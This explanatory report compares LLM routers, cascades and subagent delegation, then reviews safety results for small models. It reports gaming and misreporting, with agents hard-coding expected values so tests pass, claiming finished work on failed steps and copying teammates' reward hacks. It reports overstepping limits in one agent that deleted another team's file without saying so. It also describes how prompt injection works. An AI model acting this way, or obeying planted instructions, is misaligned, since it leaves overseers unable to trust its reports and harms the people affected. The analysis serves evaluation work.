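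*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with the simple alternative of using the best single model for every request, which in its test of expensive and cheap models was GPT-5. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including two older methods that divide work between a small model and a large one, did not match GPT-5's accuracy at any price. OpenRouter's average accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, so the result reflects that list as well as its choices.

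Most of the leading routers performed about equally well, even though some were much more complicated than others. They mainly seemed to learn which model is good at which subject. They were weak on individual questions that few models could answer, which is where choosing the right model matters most. In a separate test with 20 small models, two of the best routers correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the 410 questions that no more than three of the models got right.

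The most useful comparison for code is *Agent-as-a-Router* by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026). They ran eight models on about 10,000 programming tasks, so they knew which model would have succeeded on each one. The researchers, from several universities and the Chinese company Alibaba, also developed ACRouter, one of the routers in the test.

| Method | Short programming tasks | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
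| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Language model that reads the task | 41.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for everything | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Four lightweight trained classifiers | 46.2–47.3% | 8.9–21.4% |
| Best model for each type of task | 47.5% | |
| Language model that also sees past results | 47.7% | |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Perfect choice for each task | 57.0% | 75.9% |

The language model in the second and sixth rows was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it was given only the task, its choices were worse than using Opus for everything. Telling it the task type didn't help. Its score rose by more than 6 points when it was given each model's results on each type of task, and a simple lookup table based on the same results did almost as well. Sonnet evidently interpreted the tasks well enough but lacked information about the other models' strengths, which were often surprising. For example,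 Opus had the best average, but GLM-5 beat it on algorithm design by 47% to 25%.

The trained classifiers did well on tasks like those in their training data. On agent tasks, which require planning, searching through files and repeated debugging, they did worse than choosing a model at random, probably because they had learned to send tasks to cheaper models that could handle short tasks but not long ones. One of these cheaper models, Kimi K2.5, solved only 19% of the agent tasks. A larger classifier based on a small language model did much better, with 55% solved, but still scored just below Opus alone.

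ACRouter did best because it keeps learning from the tasks it routes. After each task, it checks the chosen model's program, mostly by running it, and stores the result. When a new task arrives, it looks up how the models did on the most similar earlier ones. These steps make it more expensive than the lightweight classifiers, but it solved more tasks per dollar than Opus.

The researchers later ran GPT-5.4, one of the eight models the routers could choose from, on all the agent tasks by itself. It solved 75%, which was 12.5 percentage points more than ACRouter and also more than any of the other routers.

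## Handing work to a stronger model partway through

A cascade, unlike a router, already has an answer to check, but the usual checks miss many wrong answers. In coding work, the handover can also hurt results. When strong models took over half-finished bug fixes along with the full record of the small model's work, they closed less than half of the gap between the small and strong models.

### Where a cascade's errors come from

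A cascade can fail in two ways:

cascade errors = wrong answers the check accepts + escalated tasks the strong model also gets wrong

Suppose a small model gets 850 of 1,000 tasks right. The check accepts 96% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The strong model can solve 80% of the tasks the small model gets wrong and 98% of those it gets right.

- Of the 150 wrong answers, the check accepts 45, which become silent errors. It escalates the other 105, and the strong model fails 21 of them.
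- Of the 850 right answers, the check escalates 34 unnecessarily, and the strong model gets about one of those wrong.

The cascade therefore makes about 67 errors, compared with 47 if the strong model did everything. If a strong call costs as much as 20 small ones, the cascade costs as much as 3,780 small calls, about a fifth of the 20,000 for the strong model alone.

The strong model would have fixed 36 of the 45 silent errors. But it would also have failed about 16 of the tasks on which the check accepted a right answer from the small model, so the cascade makes only 20 more errors than the strong model would alone. In this example, the cascade would make fewer errors than the strong model if the check accepted fewer than about 14% of the wrong answers.

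| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Silent errors | All errors | Cost, compared with the strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 96% | 30% | 45 | 67 | 19% |
| Catches more errors | 96% | 10% | 15 | 43 | 22% |
| Catches fewer errors | 96% | 60% | 90 | 103 | 14% |
| Raises more false alarms | 80% | 30% | 45 | 69 | 33% |
| Escalates at random | 86% | 86% | 129 | 136 | 19% |

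Missed errors cause most of the harm, while false alarms mostly waste money. Buying a better strong model can't make up for a weak check. Even a strong model that never failed would leave the 45 silent errors if the check stayed the same, whereas a perfect check with the existing strong model would leave 30 errors. To match the improvement in the second row without a better check, the small model would have to get about 905 tasks right instead of 850.

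### How well small models know when they are wrong

The cheapest check is to ask the small model how confident it is. A common measure of such a check is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the online school Khan Academy. Three small models read students' conversations about mathematics problems and judged whether each student had shown that they understood a particular idea. They made 2,100 judgements, each with a confidence from 0 to 100, and Burleigh compared these with the majority view of three experts. The last two columns describe a cascade, which passed low-confidence judgements to a larger model from the same developer.

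| Small model | AUROC | Judgements escalated | Saving compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 13% | 81% |

Small models evidently differ a great deal in how well their stated confidence predicts their errors. Gemini gave only three different confidence values in all 2,100 judgements, nearly always close to 100, so its cascade had little basis for choosing which judgements to pass to the large model. Of the three cascades, only Gemini's had a statistically clear loss of accuracy compared with its large model.

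The check in the Haiku cascade missed most of Haiku's errors. Haiku got about 174 judgements wrong, but the cascade escalated only 139, many of which Haiku had got right. The published agreement scores imply that the check caught roughly 55 of the errors and accepted the other 120 or so. The cascade still did well because Claude Opus 4.6, the large model, agreed with the experts only 1.2 percentage points more often than Haiku did. The cascade closed only about half of that gap.

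A check that accepts 70% of wrong answers would do much more harm where the strong model is much better than the small one. In the 1,000-task example, it would raise the cascade's errors from 67 to 115. A stricter threshold would catch more wrong answers. The GPT cascade probably caught about three-quarters of its small model's errors despite a lower AUROC, but only by escalating nearly half of all judgements.

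Haiku's confidence was also least useful on the hardest cases. Its AUROC was 0.876 when the experts all agreed and 0.620 when they didn't, although the majority view may be wrong in the disputed cases. Marking mathematics conversations is very different from coding, so a team should measure its model's AUROC on its own tasks before relying on stated confidence.

A system can instead calculate confidence from the probability the model gives each token it writes. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine confidence scores broadly of this kind, some with extra training, using eight older models on five benchmarks. The best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the gain was 4.7 to 7.3 points. But Burleigh points out that Anthropic doesn't give customers these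 token probabilities, and that OpenAI withholds them when a model is reasoning, so many teams can't use this method.

Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Escalation only helps when the current model is wrong and the next one is right, but Bouchard argues that a low confidence score often just means the task is hard for every model. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's mistakes, but the benefit disappeared when equally accurate scores also reflected how hard the task was for every model.

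A confidence threshold also doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate. A team that wants at most 5% wrong answers can't tell in advance whether to set it at 70 or 95, and the right setting can change with every new model or type of task. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the threshold with a set of plausible answers, whose size is based on past results on labelled examples. If only one answer remains, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise, it passes the task to a stronger model. This gives a statistical guarantee about the error rate, provided that new tasks resemble the labelled ones. The method suits questions with short answers better than code.

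### Other signs of trouble

A system can run the small model several times and escalate when its answers disagree, so it doesn't need the model to state its confidence. *Inference-Time Distillation* uses this check in agents, along with examples of a stronger model's work. But the answers can all be wrong. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models made five attempts at each of 50 real bugs. Llama 4 Maverick submitted a wrong fix on all five attempts for 33 of the bugs, and GPT-5 did so for 19. Five submitted fixes are therefore weak evidence that any of them works. The wrong fixes may still have differed from each other, and running them side by side could have exposed some of the errors.

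A failed test is better evidence, but a passed one can mislead, especially if the agent wrote it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long programming projects of 5 to 15 steps, with each step building on the code the agent had already written. An agent using Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with the parts of an email command in the wrong order, then changed its program to match, although a document it had been given showed the correct order. In another project, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the tests it could see but failed the hidden ones. Only 2 visible tests covered the feature it got wrong, compared with 22 hidden ones.

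Successful agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as the original program's behaviour. A team can add such a check to a cascade by having the strong model or a person write the tests before the small model starts.

A separate checker can judge the small model's work when no test exists, but general-purpose language models have done this badly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The study covered 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and 1,879 attempts at tasks in a set of apps. Five language models acted as judges, with five different sets of instructions. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the conversations, and they reached only 0.54 on the app tasks, because they gave too much weight to signs such as a confident closing message.

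Simple statistical detectors, which look for words in the record that suggest a false success, scored 0.83 and 0.95. They found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge did at the same alarm rate. These detectors need labelled examples from the same kind of work, so a new system can't use them from the first day. But a company that records which tasks its agents got wrong could train one cheaply.

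Chaining checkers together doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested chains of three checkers in which each handed its least certain cases to the next. For three types of invented content, accuracy peaked when the first checker handed over 20–30% of cases and fell when it handed over more. For another type, handing over any cases made the results worse.

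Some systems switch to a stronger model when the agent stalls. According to Lo, LiteLLM's router moves a request up one level if the agent is stuck in a retry loop. LangChain describes a mode in NVIDIA's Switchyard software that starts every task with a cheap model and switches to a larger one after repeated bad turns. Switching on stalls can catch many of a small model's failures, since about a third of those in *Pairing Matters* were stalls.

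More capable agents usually fail without stalling. In Zeng and colleagues' test, only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, and failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones on the same step. Stall detectors may become less useful as small models improve, because more of the models' failures will look like finished work.

The agent can also ask for help, or at least admit that something is wrong. Zeng and colleagues classified the agents' final reports on failed steps:

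| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete, with no problem mentioned | 52% |
| Named a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Cited the time limit | 3% |

Agents also claimed completion without mentioning a problem in 73% of successful steps. A cascade that accepted work only when the agent made that claim would accept 73% of right results and 52% of wrong ones. In the 1,000-task example, this check would leave 97 errors, 78 of them silent, at 35% of the strong model's cost. Random escalation at the same rate would leave 119 errors, so an agent's own report is useful but weak evidence.

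A model's claim that its work is complete is better evidence of success from some models than from others. Work that Claude Opus 5.5 called complete failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its work. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its claims were almost useless as evidence. These were mostly expensive models, and there is no reason to assume that a small one reports its failures more honestly.

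Giving the agent a way to ask for help also creates the risk that it gives up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares coding agents with and without a handover tool when a fault in the computer they are using blocks their work. The paper counts an agent as too persistent if it keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it can't succeed, and as too quick to hand over if it stops before it has that evidence or when it could still fix the fault. A useful test has to measure both errors, because an agent that handed over every task would never be too persistent.

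The higher the stakes, the less doubt it should take to trigger escalation, just as with a router. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the same comparison of costs to a small model that could hand over at any point while it writes. If Opus succeeds 92% of the time on the time-zone job and a wrong result costs $10, Haiku should hand over when its own chance of success is below about 89%. If a wrong result costs $1, that threshold drops to about 59%.

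Shaikh's rule assumes that the strong model has the same chance of success on every task, which is rarely true. It also needs an accurate estimate of the small model's chance of success, and Shaikh shows that confident mistakes do the most damage. In a small test with two old Qwen coding models, handing over to the stronger model in the middle of an answer beat waiting for the finished answer at the same cost. The estimate also became more accurate as the answer grew longer, which is some reason not to escalate at the first sign of doubt.

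### What the strong model inherits

The error formula assumes that the strong model does as well on an escalated task as it would have from the start. This is easy to ensure for a single question, because the system can send the strong model the original question. It is harder with a coding agent, which leaves behind altered files and a long record of its reasoning, commands and results.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, to measure the effect. They switched from a small model to a strong one at seven points in each task. The table shows the averages for tasks that the small model hadn't finished before the switch. Costs are per task and include the small model's work.

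| What the strong model received | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | Cost | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record and altered files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Small model's summary and altered files | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Altered files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing, a fresh start | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| *Small model alone* | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
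| *Strong model alone* | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Giving the stronger model the full record of the weaker model's work, the usual method, produced the worst results. With the Claude models, discarding Haiku's work and starting again raised the share of tasks solved by 10 percentage points and cost 71 cents less. The full record is expensive because Opus reprocesses it at every step. With the GPT models, starting again cost 15 cents more than passing on the record, or about 93 cents per additional bug fixed, which most companies would be willing to pay.

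In the table, the strong models seem to do worse both when they read the small model's reasoning and when they work on its code. Removing the record but keeping the altered files raised Opus's score by 3 points and Sol's by 12. Removing the files as well added another 7 points for Opus and 4 for Sol. These are rough estimates, because Ganz and colleagues ran each arrangement once per task and calculated the fresh-start results from separate runs of the two models.

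A fresh start is therefore a sensible default for bug fixes, as long as the small model's changes are easy to undo. A cascade saves money on the tasks that the small model finishes before the switch, and the table leaves those out, so it doesn't show that trying the small model first was a mistake. The switches also came at fixed points rather than after signs of trouble, so the effect may differ in a cascade that escalates only failing work.

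The small model's work is more useful in some other tasks. When a user revealed the requirements gradually over a conversation, giving the stronger model the full record closed 86% of the gap between the Claude models. In web research, it closed 96% of the gap between the GPT models. But Sol still needed 30 steps after taking over, compared with 33 when it started fresh, and the whole task cost more than using Sol from the beginning.

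Bad earlier work might matter a lot over a long project. In Zeng and colleagues' results, agents passed 70% of steps that came after a successful step, but only 14% of those that came after a failed one. Some of this difference must come from the projects, since a hard project will have many hard steps. The model also stayed the same throughout, so the result concerns inherited code in general and not the effect of handing work to a stronger model.

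### Likely faults that nobody has measured

A summary can leave out something the user said. Suppose the developer in the time-zone example adds, halfway through, that the change mustn't affect how the shop's database stores times. Haiku then gets stuck and writes Opus a summary that describes the files and the failing test but omits this instruction. Opus might fix the display by changing the stored times, and every test could still pass.

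Ganz and colleagues found that the small model's summary worked slightly better than the full record, but their test couldn't reveal whether summaries drop the user's requirements. The strong model always received the original bug report along with the summary, and the report contained the whole task. In the conversations where requirements arrived late, the researchers passed on the full record and didn't test summaries. Until someone tests summaries in such conversations, the safe practice is to send all the user's messages word for word and summarise only the agent's work.

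Escalation can also come too late. Haiku might convert the order times in the shop's live database, run the tests, and find that some fail. The tool then calls Opus, but if nobody kept a copy of the database, Opus can't start over and may not be able to tell which records Haiku had already changed. Coding benchmarks can't measure how often this happens, because they run in isolated copies of a system that the researchers can reset.

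Shaikh's rule has the same gap, since it doesn't account for anything the small model has already done. That is reasonable for money already spent but not for damage. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending messages or publishing a new version, need to be checked beforehand. That usually means a fixed rule that the small model must stop and ask, however confident it is.

### Delegating parts of a job to subagents

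A strong model that delegates keeps its own plan instead of inheriting a small model's. The main danger is that it accepts a false report of success. Suppose Opus gives ten subtasks to small models that get 95% of them right and report half of their failures as successes. There is then about a 22% chance that at least one wrong result reaches Opus as finished work.

False reports are well documented, though mostly for agents that work alone. Besides the 52% in Zeng and colleagues' test, Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failures in some kinds of customer service, but in only 3% in another kind, where the customer could also take actions. *AgentSWE* (2026) is closer to delegation because it asked coding agents to build other agents. Both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise.

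The strong model can guard against errors by checking the cheaper model's work itself. Arize's *How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing* describes a setup in which GPT-5.6 Sol makes all planning and design decisions and gives file searches, summaries and simple coding to the cheaper Terra. Sol's instructions require it to review Terra's work before producing the final change. A short code change is easy to review, but a summary of existing code is harder to check because Sol would have to read the same files itself, and a mistake in the summary could spoil the whole plan.

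Subagents also need the information the strong model has. Ganz and colleagues tested the opposite handover, in which the strong model starts and the small one finishes. When the small model received the strong model's edited files without the record of its work, the share of bugs fixed fell from 66% to 61% with the Claude models and from 81% to 75% with the GPT models. A summary written by the strong model preserved nearly all the benefit of the record. So the strong model's reasoning helps a small model, even though the small model's reasoning tends to mislead a strong one. This suggests that a sentence telling the subagent why the change is necessary, or what usually goes wrong with clock changes, may be worth adding.

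### Where dividing the work helps

Starting with the strong model can be a good way to divide a single task. With the Claude models, starting with Opus and finishing with Haiku fixed 11 percentage points more of the bugs than Haiku alone, for an extra 10 cents per task. Using Opus throughout would have fixed another 10 points but cost 34 cents more. The case is weaker for the GPT models, where finishing with Luna instead of using Sol throughout saved only 6 cents per task and fixed 5 points fewer of the bugs, a saving of $1.25 per additional failure.

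Dividing the work by type can preserve quality too. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes an experimental LiteLLM router that chooses a model for each phase of an agent's work, such as reading files or running tests. On part of SWE-bench Verified, the router matched Claude Opus 5's quality at 46% lower cost. The result comes from the company developing the router, but the reasoning is sound because an agent spends most of its turns on steps that don't need a frontier model.

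*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) makes a larger claim, based on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical mistakes and, in one configuration, also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The experiment used three budget settings and measured success on tasks not used for tuning.

The 7% covers only the cost of running the models, not the developer's time. If tuning the instructions cost $5,000 and saved 9 cents per task, a company would need about 56,000 tasks to break even, and might have to tune again after each model upgrade. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but in a real bank, telling them apart may be the hardest part.

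Much of the benefit may come from better instructions rather than from dividing the work between models. Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark* reports that rewriting the instructions for GPT-5-mini raised its success at simulated customer service by 22%, without calling a stronger model during the tasks. A team considering a cascade should first try improving the small model's instructions, which doesn't require a handover or paying for a second model.

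*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) is a practical account of running agents on three tiers of models since August 2026. A frontier model plans, reviews and decides whether changes are correct. A cheaper rented model reads large amounts of code, and a model on Mane's own computer makes changes that are already specified. Bouchard's finding that a third model adds little doesn't apply here, because the three models do different jobs instead of taking turns at the same one.

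The local model did almost as well as a frontier model at applying a change that Mane had already written down, but it was bad at checking its own work. Mane set it a task on which an honest attempt would fail the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent wrote the expected value directly into the program so that the test passed, and a cascade that relied on that test would have accepted all ten results.

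Mane also warns of steps that look mechanical but require a decision. For example, an instruction to make two settings match leaves open which one is right. The small model may pick one confidently, and every later step will build on that choice. If the model that wrote the instruction had the answer, this problem comes from dividing the work.

Under Mane's rule, a cheap model gets a step only if someone can write the test for it in advance, no model reviews its own work, and a disputed review is escalated instead of repeated. The reviewer reads the specification and the finished change but not the record of how the cheap model produced it. Leaving out the record keeps the review cheap and fits the evidence that such records mislead strong models.

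The account describes one person's setup, and all 13 configurations used models from the same family. Mane gives no overall error rate and no comparison with using the frontier model for everything, so the account can't show how much quality is lost under this arrangement. Mane does suggest a useful measure to track, the share of each model's work that reviewers accept without changes. A drop in that share after an upgrade probably means something has gone wrong, but a rise could mean either that the work improved or that the reviewers became less careful, and the team still has to find out which.

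## Checking small models for harmful compliance, hidden instructions and cheating

Cheap models are not always less safe. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful computer-use requests than the larger models in its family, but on one benchmark it was easier to hijack with hidden instructions. Cheating rates vary so much between developers' models that any effect of size is hard to see.

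### Harmful requests

Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 malicious requests for both writing code and operating a computer. The coding requests included creating malware, helping to flood a website with traffic, and building software that monitors people without their consent. The results below come from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Help Net Security article.

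| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Harmful computer-use requests refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 3.05% | 0.82% |

Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse 15.7% of the malicious coding requests, compared with 33.4% for its predecessor. On the computer-use test, it refused more often than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 similarly reports that Opus refused malicious requests least often of the models tested as agents.

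A model can achieve a high refusal rate on malicious requests by refusing everything, so that rate means little without the refusal rate on legitimate requests. Opus 5.5, which had a low refusal rate, also helped more than any other model with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which can serve attackers as well as defenders. Its low refusal rate may therefore come partly from a more permissive policy rather than a failure to recognise malice. Haiku 5.5 more clearly improved on Haiku 4.5, because it refused more malicious requests and also helped with more of the permitted security tasks.

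Refusal rates can change a lot between versions of similar models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company had tested. Two months later, its successor refused malicious requests least. The findings come from different tests, but size probably doesn't explain the change, because both models belong to the same class.

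Haiku 5.5 did much better with harmful requests in chat, where 99.71% of its responses were harmless. However, Anthropic ran that test with nearly the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that it uses on its own website. A company that builds a tiered system usually writes its own system prompt. Pogorelec reports that without a system prompt, Haiku 5.5 handled long conversations about weapons worse than Haiku 4.5. A team should therefore test the model with the system prompt it will use.

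These tests also left out some of Anthropic's production protections, such as monitoring. Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but lighter than those on Anthropic's other recent models. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. So a strong model that refuses less often may still help an attacker less in practice, because the software around it blocks more.

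### Hidden instructions

Any page or file the model reads could contain a planted command, such as one to send out the online shop's customer list, so prompt injection doesn't require a malicious user. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 against adaptive attackers, who change their approach when an attack fails. It largely matched the company's frontier models at resisting these attacks in coding and computer use.

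On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, which tests the safety and security of AI models, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use, where the model operates programs through the screen.

This weakness matters because Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for filling in forms, entering data and moving information between apps. An agent doing this work may read text written by strangers while logged in to the company's accounts. The model is also meant for summarising and classifying large amounts of text, so in many tiered systems it will read far more outside material than the strong model.

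Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in which people attacked agents with hidden instructions. Gray Swan reports that, in the previous generation of models, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) as against Opus 4.5 (0.5%), with Sonnet 4.5 in between (1.0%).

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 outside pages a day, one page in 1,000 contains an attack, and Haiku 4.5 reads 95% of the pages while Opus 4.5 reads the rest. At those success rates:

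| Who reads the pages | Successful attacks in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Opus for everything | 1.5 |
| Haiku for 95%, Opus for 5% | 3.8 |
| Haiku for everything | 3.9 |

Nearly all the successful attacks in the mixed system come through Haiku. Replacing Opus with a model that no attack could fool would prevent only about one successful attack a year. A company that wants to reduce this risk should therefore look first at the model that does the reading, even if the strong model makes all the important decisions.

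The share of pages that contain an attack is invented, and ordinary attackers may be less skilled than the people who enter such competitions. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once against Haiku 4.5 and a 39% chance against Opus 4.5.

Newer strong models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, which would be serious for an agent that faces many attacks.

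The Claude 4.5 results suggest that, among models from the same developer and generation, larger ones resist these attacks better. Across developers, however, Gray Swan found that capability was at most weakly related to resistance, and that a model's family predicted resistance much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models available when Gray Swan tested it, but also the most vulnerable. Moving the reading to a larger model from another company could therefore make a system easier to attack.

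The reading model's permissions also matter. A subagent that can only read pages and write summaries can't send the customer list anywhere. It could still copy the hidden instruction into its summary, and the strong model might then trust the instruction because it came from its own subagent. Testing the small model alone won't show whether the strong model does this.

### Cheating on tasks

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each version of a task runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example,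 an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
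| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The headline results don't include Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, so they can't show whether the cheapest models from Anthropic and OpenAI cheat more than the companies' larger models. The closest comparisons suggest that price makes little difference near the top of the price range. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, but the two cheated equally often. Sol belongs to a cheaper line than Astra and cheated only 0.3 percentage points more.

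Cheating rates differ far more between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs, and in Zeng and colleagues' test of long programming projects, its claims to have finished its work were almost useless as evidence that it had.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lower-priced line, had the worst of these results. It also belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4, so its rate could reflect its age, size or training. Developer and generation don't explain all the differences between models, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Gray Swan dates its reports on the two six days apart.

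Weaker models may also cheat more often simply because they get stuck more often. If a model can do a task honestly with probability *p*, and it cheats on a share *c* of the tasks it can't do, then

share of tasks with cheating = (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose *c* is 10% for two models whose chances of honest success match the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The weaker model would cheat on 6.1% of tasks and the stronger one on 2.9%, although both are equally likely to cheat when stuck. In a tiered system, a small model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks it gets. Assigning it only work it can do should reduce cheating, while having it retry difficult tasks until the tests pass gives it more opportunities to cheat.

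More capable models cheat too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. The US standards agency NIST warns that cheating could become a bigger threat to evaluations if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. A small model's cheating may be easier to spot, but only if someone reads the code. The small model on Mane's computer, for example, wrote the expected value directly into the program.

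### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's surroundings can affect cheating more than anything in the table above. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems or other tasks with automated checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

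When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the example they saw, 34% cheated.

The cheating also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

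This matters for delegation because a strong model may run many small subagents that share files or notes. If one subagent cheats, the others could follow its example, and rejecting the cheat wouldn't be enough if they could still see it. A cascade carries the same risk if it gives the strong model a record of the small model's failed attempts. Vaid's agents were themselves frontier models, so a strong model can't be relied on to ignore a bad example. Starting the strong model without that record keeps it from seeing any cheating or mistaken reasoning by the small model.

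None of these experiments compares small subagents with large ones. But cheap models make it affordable to run many agents at once, and each additional agent is one more that could cheat.

### Small models from other developers

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another common choice for cheap work. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are not open-weight, did worse. Z.ai makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes Kimi, which Cloudflare used for the documentation checks in its code reviews.

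Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In its November 2026 competition, people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Of the 24 ranked models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. The hardest was GPT-6.1 Terra, from OpenAI's mid-priced line, at 0.3%. A cheaper model can therefore be very hard to break if its developer has trained and protected it well.

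OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did slightly worse than its more expensive one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the tracker's tests of attempts to get help with weapons. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of breaking Sol's chemical weapons safeguards in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 3.3% and 2.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse than both, at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and it differed more from either OpenAI model than they did from each other.

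Several open-weight models had poor results, but they also differ from closed models in developer, training method and size, so the results don't show that publishing a model's weights makes it cheat. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does have to supply the monitoring and blocking that a commercial developer might provide, and the comparison should include that cost even when the model is free.

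### How much harm a weaker model can do

A less capable model may do less damage when it misbehaves. In one of Anthropic's tests of multi-stage cyberattacks, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, while Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%, Pogorelec reports. In another test, on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Haiku ran code of its own choosing in only 4 of 410 attempts. Anthropic switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for these tests.

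A rough measure of the danger is

chance of harm = share of malicious requests not refused × chance of carrying one out

For Haiku, this comes to about 0.5% (15.7% × 3.3%). Opus 5.5 would have to refuse 99.2% of malicious requests to match that. A weak model that sometimes agrees to help with a sophisticated cyberattack may therefore be less dangerous than a strong one that almost always refuses.

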